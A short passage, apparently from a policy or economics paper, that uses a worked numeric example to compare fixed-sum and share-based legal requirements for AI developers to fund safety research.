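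Drug review comes closest to combining a private payer with a predictable sum. A safety law could similarly require each developer to fund a fixed amount of safety research instead of a share. In the first example of this section, a fixed requirement of 33.3 units would leave the price of further capability research at $1. The firm would still do 100 units of capability research if that remained profitable, and its total research would rise to 133.3 units. Safety research would get a reliable sum, all of it new spending by the firm, but capability research would not slow down.
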